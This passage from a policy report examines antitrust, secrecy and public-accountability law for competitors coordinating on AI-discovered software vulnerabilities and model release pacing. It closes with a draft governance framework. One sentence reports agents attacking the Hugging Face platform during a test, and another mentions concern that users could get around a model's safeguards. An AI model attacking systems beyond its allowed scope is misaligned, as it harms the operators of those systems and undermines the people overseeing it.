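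Another clause lists conduct that the act does not permit:

- fixing prices
- dividing a market between competitors
- monopolising a market or trying to
- boycotting, which here means jointly refusing to deal with someone
- exchanging price or cost information, customer lists or information about "future competitive planning"

Some of the conduct on this list can be legal. Companies that exchange cost information, for example, lose the act's protection, and a court would judge the exchange under ordinary antitrust law.

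The act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. If it lapses, companies can still use a contract to keep a report confidential, but the contract cannot stop a customer who never signed it from bringing an antitrust claim.

Without the act, companies could still rely on a joint statement of 10 April 2014 from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share the enforcement of federal antitrust law. The agencies wrote that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is technical and very different from prices, output or business plans. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that guidance of this kind controls only how the agencies use their own enforcement powers. A state or a private plaintiff can still sue, although the court may find the agencies'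 reasoning persuasive.

The 2014 statement still applies. Stanley Woodward, who currently runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, referred to it as current guidance on 17 September 2026 and said the administration was considering whether to update it for AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. But in December 2024 the agencies withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors from which the statement took its method of analysis, and they had issued no replacement by August 2026, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article critical of the AI companies.

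A group that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The group describes its plan, and the department says whether it currently intends to bring a challenge. In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute received a favourable letter for a programme in which power companies would share information about cyber threats and vulnerabilities. The department cleared a similar platform from the security company CyberPoint in October 2014.

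The review process is still available, but a letter covers only the conduct described in the request, and the department can later change its position. The possibility of a reversal matters more than usual because at least three people have led the Antitrust Division in 2026. The department also normally publishes the request and its answer. A group sharing flaws could accept publication because it would need to describe only its procedures. The speed of a review depends on the department's priorities. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

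### Routes for wider agreements

Companies that want to do more than share flaws have three other options. The mildest is to register a joint research project under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. A court must then judge the project by the rule of reason, and anyone who wins a lawsuit over it receives their actual losses plus legal costs, instead of triple their losses. This could suit AI developers that want to build a scanning tool together.

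One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) suggested handling AI safety through a standards body. Such a body can register under the same act, but the reduced damages apply only to the organisation, not to the companies that take part.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act provides much stronger protection to companies that coordinate under a voluntary agreement supervised by the government. The president must first find a possible direct threat to national defence, a term the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. A Senate-confirmed official then sponsors the agreement and certifies that it is necessary. The attorney general must also consult the FTC's chair and find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not work.

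Government officials chair the meetings and keep full transcripts, and the Justice Department and FTC can attend. The officials can close sessions to the public for reasons such as national security. Companies have a defence against antitrust claims if they can prove that they followed the agreement. Most of the Defense Production Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, but Congress exempted section 708 from the expiry date.

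The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 during the pandemic to let companies coordinate supplies of masks, medicines and other medical goods. Its agreement took effect in August 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency. That is too slow for a single urgent flaw, but the process could work for a standing group. There seems to be no public sign that the government has started one for AI-discovered vulnerabilities.

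Congress can also write a new exemption and choose its scope. In 1990 it gave television companies a three-year antitrust exemption to develop joint guidelines on violent programmes, but did not exempt boycotts. An exemption for AI safety could have similar limits, but Congress would have to define "safety" carefully enough that companies couldn't use the exemption to cover ordinary business plans.

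| Route | Who must approve | What it covers | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 information-sharing act | Nobody | Sharing flaws, fixes and help against cyber threats | Courts decide disputes afterwards |
| 2014 statement | Nobody | Technical information about cyber threats | The agencies can still investigate |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | The plan described in the request | The department can withdraw its support |
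| Registered joint research | Nobody, but the companies must notify both agencies within 90 days | Research and development, with reduced damages | Public notice, then the rule of reason |
| Section 708 agreement | A sponsoring official and the attorney general, after a presidential finding | Actions within the agreement | Official chair, transcripts and monitoring by both agencies |
| New exemption | Congress and normally the president | Whatever Congress specifies | Whatever Congress requires |

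### Five items on one agenda

Suppose five competitors meet to discuss the flaw in the free checkout program. Three have built the program into their own products, and the other two develop AI models and sell code scanning.

#### Details of the flaw

The three suppliers tell one another which line of code is faulty, how an attacker could reach it and how to block the attack. The antitrust clause of the 2015 act covers this exchange. If the act lapsed, the suppliers could rely on the 2014 statement, and they would have a strong case under the rule of reason because their customers benefit when they fix a shared flaw. Even while in force, the act does not protect remarks about future competitive planning, such as one company's plan to drop its checkout product in the spring.

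#### A joint patch date

The suppliers need 10, 25 and 40 days to prepare their patches. If they all wait until day 40, the fastest supplier's customers spend 30 days without a patch that already exists. If the fastest publishes on day 10, it exposes the other suppliers' customers for 15 and 30 days. A joint date therefore has a benefit that the companies could cite in court under the rule of reason.

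The law is less settled on whether competitors may agree on when to release a patch. The 2015 act protects help in mitigating a threat but not exchanges about future competitive planning, and a release date could count as either. The Justice Department has also challenged a shared date before. In 1969 it accused the big US carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, partly by agreeing to install it on the same date. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. Software suppliers have a safety reason to coordinate that the carmakers lacked, because a supplier that patches early may reveal a flaw in its rivals' products.

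The suppliers would face less antitrust risk if they chose the earliest workable date, applied it only to the security patch and let anyone publish immediately if attacks began. No court seems to have ruled on a joint patch date. A single business review letter could cover the general procedure, so the suppliers wouldn't need a new one for every flaw.

#### The price of AI scanning

The two AI developers want to agree on what to charge small shops for a scan. No existing guidance or safe harbour would protect a private agreement on price. The 2015 act excludes both price fixing and exchanges of price information. Good intentions would not make the agreement lawful, because the Supreme Court held in 1982 that doctors could not agree even on maximum fees.

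Each developer can still decide on its own to scan small shops' code at a low price, or volunteers' code for free. A nonprofit such as the Linux Foundation could ask each developer separately for an offer, as long as it did not share one developer's offer with the other.

#### Refusing a rival early access

If a sixth company asks for early access to a model that can find such flaws, the developer can usually lawfully refuse if it makes the decision on its own, because US companies can generally choose their customers. A company with monopoly power has less freedom under section 2 of the Sherman Act, though courts rarely force such a company to deal with a rival. California will also have its own ban on monopolisation from 2027, according to Legal 500.

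If the five competitors jointly refuse an applicant, their decision may be a boycott, which the 2015 act does not protect. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court held that this kind of exclusion is automatically illegal only if the group has market power or controls something its rivals need to compete. Other groups can defend themselves under the rule of reason, for example by showing that they apply the same security requirements to every applicant.

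*The “Safety” Cartel* cites an April analysis on the competition-policy site ProMarket for the claim that Project Glasswing's exclusive access to Mythos Preview could breach section 1. The claim is fairly weak if Anthropic alone chooses the members, as its public statements suggest. It would be stronger if partners such as Google and Microsoft could keep a competitor out. GC3's hackathon results make early access to Mythos look less essential, which also weakens the claim. Anthropic could seek approval of its admission rules through a business review letter, but there is no public record of a request.

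#### Jointly delaying a model

The two AI developers agree to hold back their next models for three months. Neither the 2015 act nor the 2014 statement was written for such an agreement, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat the delay as an agreement to restrict output, which is illegal per se. The firm thinks a court would view developers very differently if they paid for safety research together but chose their own timetables.

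A safety justification might not make the agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low fees would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Courts have not settled whether the rule of reason would apply to a delay that was part of a genuine joint safety project. A section 708 agreement or a new exemption could give firm protection.

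A shorter delay would be harder to classify. Suppose the developers agree to wait two weeks so that suppliers can patch flaws that the new models would easily find. This resembles an embargo more than a slowdown of AI development, but the developers are still agreeing on release dates for competing products. It would be legally safer for the suppliers to tell each developer when the patches will be ready and let each choose its own release date.

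### The dispute over an exemption for AI developers

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower AI progress so that safety work could keep up. He worried that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and cited a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. He proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, but acknowledged that some of this coordination was "legally challenging".

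Accounts of what the companies wanted from the government differ. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Holland & Knight list an agreement to limit the computing power used in training among the possible forms of coordination, and a waiver for conversations might not protect such an agreement.

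OpenAI was less interested in a waiver. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not need to wait for one, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and that the three needed no waiver to talk about it.

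FTC chair Andrew Ferguson gave the best-known reply: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." A moat is business jargon for anything that protects a company from competitors. Ferguson thought the AI companies wanted new rules that would keep rivals out and an exemption that would let them cooperate with each other. Koenig's headline later attributed this view to the administration, although Ferguson had said on 15 September that he was expressing a personal opinion and that President Trump would set AI policy.

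Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes a blunter post by David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, and to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". His advice is sound for a company that acts alone. But he also wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for the companies to "agree not to build it", and an agreement is what creates the risk under section 1.

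Woodward was more welcoming and offered to meet any leading AI developer with a concern, but he said on 17 September that nobody had asked. The approaches Koenig reported may have come later or gone to other officials. The Justice Department had been watching such cooperation before the dispute. In April, its then acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, told a conference that his staff talked "every single day" about information-sharing and collaboration in AI, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

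Smaller companies and advocates of stricter enforcement shared Ferguson's suspicion. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for a waiver a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that some members of Congress also feared a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

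Several lawyers think existing law already gives the companies enough room to cooperate. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division under President Biden, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security was not illegal and so needed no exemption. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can do more safety work together than the debate suggests. These arguments are convincing for sharing flaws, testing models and reporting attacks, but less so for a joint limit on training, where the legal advice from Mondaq and Holland & Knight is much more cautious.

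Private lawsuits are the best reason for that caution. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. The subscribers did not object to any company slowing down by itself, the Associated Press reported (Huamani, 2026). Their evidence of an agreement included Amodei's essay, the other companies' public support for it and a July statement by senior employees at several developers.

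The subscribers face two difficulties. First, publicly supporting a proposal does not commit a company to it, and companies have broad protection when they jointly ask the government for a new law. Second, the subscribers must show that the agreement harmed them. Legal 500 describes a recent case in which a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google had held back innovation in search, because the consumers had no evidence that they would otherwise have had better products. The AI case seems to have no public ruling yet, but the companies have to pay for a defence even if the government never objects to their talks.

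In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published views from antitrust experts across the political spectrum. Most rejected an antitrust exemption but thought that guidance or review letters issued promptly would help. One warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the agencies had neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against lost competition, and preferred guidance to a law because guidance is easier to withdraw.

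On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation that would avoid part of the antitrust problem. His ideas included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If Congress imposed the wait, competitors would not need to agree on a delay among themselves. Amodei also said that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, a decision a company can lawfully make on its own.

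### The same meeting under EU and UK law

EU competition law applies to agreements that affect competition in the EU, even if the companies meet in Washington. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition by their purpose or their effect. It also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement. In 2009 the EU's highest court held that a single meeting could be enough for a concerted practice. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

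An agreement can be exempt from the ban if it improves products or technology, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. Companies normally judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, though they can ask the Commission for informal guidance on new questions. The three checkout suppliers could probably justify sharing details of the flaw and agreeing on a short joint embargo, but almost certainly couldn't justify an agreement on scanning prices.

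The EU has no equivalent of the antitrust clause in the 2015 act. Its 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires member countries to let important organisations exchange information about vulnerabilities, but under its preamble these exchanges must comply with competition law.

A case about diesel cars suggests how the Commission might treat a joint delay. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held technical meetings about exhaust-cleaning systems. In 2021 the Commission found that they had agreed not to compete by cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required, and fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of the technical cooperation, such as a standard design for the opening where drivers add the cleaning fluid. AI developers could likewise share a method for testing models, but would be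 at risk if they agreed not to build better ones. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that the Commission has little sympathy for the idea that less competition would make AI safer.

The UK's Competition Act 1998 contains a very similar ban, which the Competition and Markets Authority enforces. In February 2026 the authority opened an investigation into whether large hotel chains had shared information through a common data provider, according to Mayer Brown. That case concerns commercial data, so it gives companies little reason to fear sharing a technical description of a software flaw.

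British ministers can also exclude an agreement from the ban for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy. They did this in 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate food supplies during the pandemic. A similar order could let the two AI developers delay a model in Britain, but they would need legal protection in the United States and the EU to delay it worldwide.

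## Secrecy and public accountability

Minutes can help competitors defend themselves in an antitrust case. They can also let the public check, months later, what officials asked of companies and what the companies got in return. None of the organizers of the closed US meetings in 2026 seems to have published minutes, and the law probably did not require most of them to.

### Four separate secrets

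A closed meeting can conceal the flaw, the meeting itself, who attended and what they decided. Suppose that five days after the finder reports the checkout flaw, Treasury officials call together the two volunteers, the three companies that copied the program and a payment company. The patch comes out on day 47, and the finder publishes the full details on day 77.

| Secret | What secrecy protects | When the reason runs out |
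|---|---|---|
| The flaw | Shops that have no patch yet | When users have had time to install the patch |
| The fact of the meeting | The flaw, if news of the meeting would show attackers where to look | When the flaw is public |
| The participants | The flaw, if the names point to one program | When the flaw is public, or later if a name would expose an intelligence source |
| The decisions | The flaw, and frank discussion | Mostly when the flaw is public |

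On day 5, attackers would learn which program to search from a public notice naming these companies, but not from one that mentioned only a Treasury meeting with "software suppliers". By day 77, anyone can read how the flaw works, so publishing the meeting's date or guest list can't reveal it.

The decisions may matter most to people who took no part in them. For example, the officials might have let the payment company start blocking long delivery instructions on day 6, while shops using other payment companies had no protection until day 47. The owner of a shop robbed on day 30 would want to know who made that choice and why. Publishing the answer on day 77 would help an attacker very little.

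The best reason to keep a meeting secret is to protect unpatched code, but some meetings do not concern any particular flaw. Reports suggest that Bessent and Powell gave the banks only a general warning in April. If so, that reason did not apply to their meeting.

### When advisers must meet in public

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to keep track of the outside groups that advise the government. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), covers any committee, panel or "similar group" that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice or recommendations. It excludes groups made up entirely of federal employees.

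A group covered by the act must file a charter before it first meets, stating its purpose, its cost and the official it reports to. Its members must also represent a balance of views, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. The General Services Administration, which oversees these committees, reissued its rules in December 2025. The rules, in the eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), require the agency that sponsors a committee to announce each meeting in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least seven days ahead, and they allow the public to attend. The minutes must list everyone present and describe what they discussed and resolved, and the chair must certify them within 90 days.

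An agency head can close a meeting by giving written reasons under the Government in the Sunshine Act. The permitted reasons include protecting classified information, trade secrets and, for financial regulators, information that could endanger a bank if released too soon. The group could therefore discuss an unpatched flaw in secret, but it must still keep minutes of the meeting and publish a summary of its activities at least once a year.

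Many meetings fall outside the act. The rules exclude groups that only exchange facts with officials, meetings where each person gives individual advice, and meetings where an agency gives its own views to the private sector. They also exclude groups whose work is mainly operational, such as carrying out government decisions, if a statute or presidential directive specifically authorises that work.

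Suppose CISA calls in the three checkout companies. On Monday they report which versions contain the flaw, and on Tuesday each company separately recommends a patch date. Neither meeting comes under the act, because the companies only exchanged facts at the first and gave individual advice at the second. If CISA then asks the three to meet every month and agree on recommendations for all future embargoes, it has probably created an advisory committee.

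Courts have also read the act narrowly. In 2005 a federal appeals court considered Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, which critics said had let industry lobbyists take part as if they were members. The court held that a group of officials becomes an advisory committee only if outsiders have a vote or a veto over its decisions. Under this ruling, a company can attend every meeting and strongly influence the result without triggering the act.

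### The bank meeting and Gold Eagle

The act probably did not apply to the 7 April bank meeting because, according to the unnamed sources, Bessent and Powell were giving the banks advice, not seeking it. The act also exempts committees the Federal Reserve sets up or uses, though it is unclear whether that exemption would cover a group the Fed shared with the Treasury.

The answer could change if the officials asked the bankers for a joint recommendation, for example on how regulators should treat banks that patch slowly, and if the same people kept meeting. Nobody has published an agenda, invitation or notes that would settle this. A journalist could request these papers from the Treasury under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to many federal records. The Act does not cover the vice-president's office, so a journalist would have less chance of learning what Vance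 told the technology companies in April.

Gold Eagle's main work also seems to fall outside the 1972 act. Confirming flaws, merging duplicates and coordinating patches are operational tasks, and the president ordered them. Under the rules, though, an operational group may come under the act if it becomes mainly advisory. For example, engineers from five companies might meet Treasury officials every Tuesday to merge duplicate reports. If they began spending most of those meetings agreeing on whether the government should rank payment software above water-plant software, they would be acting as advisers, and the Treasury should give the group a charter and keep minutes.

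Applying this test to Gold Eagle requires knowing which companies belong, whether they meet as a group, and whether they recommend policies or only supply facts and labour. The Treasury has published none of this. It also does not seem to have published a charter for Gold Eagle or an explanation of why one is not needed.

The same test applies to the AI framework that the White House completed in August. The act did not apply if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each sent their own comments on the draft, but it might have if officials had asked the three to work out a common position over several meetings.

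### CIPAC and its successor

Infrastructure companies used to advise the government jointly in a closed forum. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 lets the secretary of homeland security exempt an advisory committee from the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The DHS notice *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* (2006) created the best-known exempt committee, usually called CIPAC. It brought officials together with infrastructure owners and operators in 16 sectors, including energy, water and finance.

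CIPAC's meetings were closed but followed rules. According to CISA (2024), an official checked each agenda beforehand and posted an outline online except in urgent cases. A compliance officer attended every meeting and kept out anyone not on its roster. Participants could not use what they learned there to win government contracts. The public could still request CIPAC's records under the Freedom of Information Act, although exemptions covered much of the sensitive material. CIPAC did not handle ordinary briefings, so Bessent and Powell would not have needed it for the bank meeting described in the press.

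DHS renewed CIPAC's charter for two more years in September 2024, according to its *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024). Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, ended the council six months later. The council still had no replacement in April 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* (2026). The government therefore lacked its main closed forum for joint advice from the companies that run power and water systems when Anthropic announced Mythos that month.

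On 1 July 2026 the department published a notice creating CIPAC's successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). According to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, CISA manages it, and some of its councils will deal with threats that cross several sectors, such as zero-days. AFCEA's *CISA Establishes New Advisory Council To Strengthen Critical Infrastructure* adds that the meetings are closed but CISA must post an agenda for each. ANCHOR-CI will run for two years unless the secretary extends it.

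ANCHOR-CI is exempt from the 1972 act, as CIPAC was, although CyberScoop described the exemption as a key difference between them. A more important change may be who chooses the members. CIPAC's industry councils formed and governed themselves, and their member organisations picked their own representatives. CyberScoop reports that CISA will appoint the members of ANCHOR-CI. That could help officials bring in companies the old councils overlooked, and CISA promises a wider range of partners in its announcement, reproduced in HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*. Appointing the members also gives officials more power to choose advisers who agree with them.

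ANCHOR-CI could give the government joint advice on AI-discovered vulnerabilities, including how Gold Eagle should rank them. However, the homeland security secretary holds the power to exempt such a group, while the treasury secretary leads Gold Eagle, so the Treasury would need to work through CISA or find another exemption. There is no public sign that it has done either.

### Government by phone call

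On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. Officials called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already on their way to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning. An unnamed official said he did so "unbeknownst to anybody". Sacks reportedly told Trump that some in the industry feared a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system. Trump said publicly that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

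Frazier and Rozenshtein, who both work at law schools, thought the draft order was very mild because it was voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing. They accepted that it had drawbacks, including that it let officials favor some companies when choosing trusted partners. They objected mainly that one private call could stop the order because the administration had no reliable process for settling disagreements about AI. Without the order, they argued, the government would still get access to new models, but through what the former White House adviser Dean Ball called "opaque and essentially lawless" back channels. They also predicted that officials without an orderly process would overreact when a serious attack came.

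The call did not stop the order, which Trump signed 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. But the signed version cut the government's time with a new model from 90 days to 30. The change suited the developers who had worried about delay. It may have been a reasonable compromise, but outsiders cannot tell who asked for it or what arguments persuaded the president.

The essay is better evidence about access to the president than about closed meetings in general. It relies on unnamed officials for its account of the phone call and does not discuss the bank meeting or missing minutes. Frazier and Rozenshtein are also not neutral. Frazier and Ball had proposed a similar review period, and a separate author note in Lawfare, which published the essay, lists Rozenshtein as a member of Anthropic's technical staff. The note under the essay gives only his academic and think-tank posts, so he may have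 joined the company later.

The June export ban is a more worrying example, if the reports are right. The Commerce Department imposed it through a private "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports without setting a published rule for everyone. Schneider (2026) wrote in *Emergency Pod* that the department apparently sent the letter because of both a concern that users could get around the model's safeguards and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and develops its own AI models, so the public has good reason to want to know what Jassy told officials. He may simply have reported a danger, as a responsible partner should.

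*America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, criticised decisions with "no clear standard, public explanation, or predictable process". Informal decisions are also hard to challenge. Anthropic could go to court when the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, but it had no comparable formal decision to challenge when officials reportedly asked it in May to stop admitting organisations to Project Glasswing. Outsiders do not know whether Anthropic resisted, bargained or agreed.

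### What closed meetings protect

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, argues that companies spoke candidly in CIPAC because the public could not attend (FDD, 2026). This is plausible, since an engineer might admit in private that her company needs another 40 days to write a patch, but not if her customers could read it the next morning. CISA gave a more direct reason for the exemption, which was that an open meeting would automatically disclose any sensitive information presented there.

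Closed meetings can also be faster. The 1972 act normally requires seven days' notice, which is as long as Anthropic and Google initially give a supplier to fix a flaw that is already under attack. An agency head can shorten the notice in exceptional circumstances but must publish the reasons, and publishing them might alert other attackers.

These are good reasons to close a meeting before there is a patch, but much weaker reasons to hide the names of participating organisations afterwards. CIPAC had a public membership roster and normally posted its agendas, yet FDD credits it with encouraging candour. The roster did not show who attended each meeting, so CIPAC's example is better evidence for naming member organisations than for naming individual engineers, whom hackers might target.

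Protecting candour is also a better reason for hiding who said what than for hiding what the group decided. In the checkout case, officials could reveal on day 77 that the group had chosen a 47-day embargo and warned one payment company early, without revealing which supplier had asked for more time.

Some information should stay secret for longer. Many hospitals take months to install a patch, and a list of hospitals that had told officials they were behind would help criminals choose targets. The government may also have learned of an attack from a spy or an intercepted message, and publishing the details could expose that source. Regulators might want to keep a bank's name off a published attendance list for fear that its customers would panic, although there is no public report of a panic after Bloomberg named five of the banks at the April meeting within days. Each of these reasons justifies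 removing particular details from a published record, but not withholding the whole record.

The December encryption briefings are harder to judge, because organisations may need years to replace their encryption, and publishing the discovery early could help someone read their messages in the meantime. But eight companies have already signed a public statement about the risk, and naming the organisation that briefed them seems unlikely to help an attacker unless the name itself pointed to the method.

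### Promises and publications

Anthropic promised to report by 6 July on what it had learned from Project Glasswing and which flaws its partners had fixed. It published its main update on 22 May, 45 days into the project, and has since updated its figures for open-source software. Gold Eagle's officials promised repairs and a secure distribution system but do not seem to have promised to publish any results.

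| | Project Glasswing | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Anthropic named its launch partners, but not most of the roughly 200 members | The government has named none |
| Flaws | A total for partners and detailed counts for open-source software | No figures |
| Patches | 629 known patches for open-source flaws by 2 November, but apparently no total for partners | No figures |
| Rules | A disclosure policy and a rough admission test, but not the security requirements | Instructions for submitting reports, but not the rules for ranking flaws or reading reports |

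Anthropic met its deadline but kept only part of its promise. It does not seem to have published how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws now have patches. That figure would measure the programme's effect on safety much better than the number of discoveries does. Some partners may not want it published, because customers could then see how slowly the partners were fixing their products.

Anthropic reports its own figures, but it has published enough for outsiders to find problems with them. Garrity could show that the company's list of fixed flaws did not match its summary only because both were public. Outsiders cannot check Gold Eagle's work in this way. Nearly five months after the launch, its officials have not even announced that the distribution system is ready.

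### Who could check

Congress can request the figures in private, and members have shown some interest in the subject. At a hearing in April, Mark Montgomery of FDD warned that CISA could not set up information-sharing agreements with industry without its division that manages partnerships, Federal News Network reported. That hearing took place before Gold Eagle existed. The early December hearing where Representative Waters raised the FinCEN breach was about how well financial regulators protect themselves.

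Neither the Treasury's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, nor the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, appears to have published an audit of Gold Eagle. The programme is new, and these audits often take a year or more. The 2015 information-sharing act may provide another check. It requires the inspectors general of seven departments and agencies, including the Treasury, to report every two years on how the government shares information about cyber threats. They should examine Gold Eagle if its submissions fall under the act. But their next joint report is probably not due until late 2027, and Congress would first have to renew the act.

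Project Glasswing has no equivalent watchdog, because inspectors general oversee government agencies and Anthropic is a private company. An inspector general could examine what officials asked Anthropic to do, including the reported request in May, but not how the company chose the project's members.

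## What a framework should require

Officials and companies could settle many of these disputes by agreeing on rules for the next meeting before anyone knows which flaw it will concern. The main published proposals deal mostly with money, staff, tools and deadlines, and much less with who may call a meeting, whom to admit or when to release the minutes.

### What others have proposed

Writing on Luta Security's site when Gold Eagle launched, Moussouris advised organisations to start small by practising on known bugs before handling new ones. She also recommended measuring how many flaws they fix, how long the fixes take and how often the same bugs return, before and after a programme starts. She advised anyone storing details of unpatched flaws to plan for a break-in.

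Her last recommendation was to change who pays. Governments should consider liability laws for companies that sell software, fund open-source maintainers, and make companies spend a share of their closed-source profits on the open-source code they use. Until liability laws pass, buyers could write liability into their contracts. The funding and the levy on profits would direct money to the people who write patches, but the levy would be hard to divide. At a rate of 0.1%, a company with $1 billion in closed-source profit would owe $1 million, which somebody would have to split among perhaps hundreds of open-source programs.

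On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the text of the letter, urges every organisation to treat cyber defence like an emergency. It calls on governments to fund essential services that lack staff and to expand trusted-access programmes faster, and on AI companies to provide "significant funding", training and hands-on help. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) noted that the letter contains no amounts. It also has no deadlines, and several signatories sell the tools they want others to adopt.

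The most concrete changes are to disclosure deadlines. According to the 20 November 2026 issue of Hackaday's *This Week In Security*, Google Project Zero will no longer wait 30 days after a patch before publishing details of a flaw. It will publish them 90 days after reporting the flaw, whether or not a patch exists, and will shorten this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic will allow 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 for others, for reports made from 1 January 2027. Both companies argue that attackers can now find the same flaws quickly.

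Anthropic has also decided to wait another 30 days and then publish its overdue reports. That could expose hundreds of unpatched flaws from the spring alone.

The security company Akamai made a narrower proposal in October, after several embargoes failed. Its advice, which the 30 October issue of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) summarises as "protect first, publish second", is that security firms should send customers protection privately and wait to publish blog posts until the official advisory is out.

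Legislators have proposed changes too. Section 1706 of the House defence bill would renew the 2015 information-sharing act. MeriTalk reports that the section would also require the government to keep the ability to share threat information in real time and to offer technical help to those who use it. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, describes a planned amendment that would write CISA's authority over the CVE catalogue into law and create a 15-member board to set the catalogue's priorities.

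The most direct suggestion about who should convene such work came from Anthropic, which wrote in April that an independent body of public and private organisations "might be the ideal home" for it in the medium term. Liverton Security, a security firm, called this "a governance architecture being built alongside the technical capability", which overstates a single tentative sentence. On 6 October Anthropic announced that Project Glasswing's members would move into one of three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program, so the company still runs the programme.

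### Thirteen clauses

The framework below combines these proposals with existing practice. The last column separates what others have proposed or already do from what is inference.

| Clause | Rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Call a meeting if an unpatched flaw affects at least three suppliers, if attackers are using a shared flaw, or if a new model makes such flaws much easier to find | Inference |
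| Convenor | Choose a body in advance that sells no related product, gathers no intelligence and cannot punish those who attend | Anthropic suggested independence; the three exclusions are inference |
| Admission | Publish a test that admits anyone who can write a patch, block an attack or confirm the flaw, and who passes a security check; give rejected applicants reasons once the flaw is public | Inference, building on Anthropic's admission test |
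| Conflicts of interest | Members declare rival products and investments, don't trade or advertise on what they learn, and don't vote on a rival's admission | Akamai on publicity; the rest is inference |
| Agenda | Circulate a written agenda and have an antitrust lawyer present who can stop the discussion | CIPAC checked agendas and had a compliance officer; the lawyer's power is inference |
| Labels | Put a Traffic Light Protocol label on every document, with the date it lapses | FIRST's labels; the date is inference |
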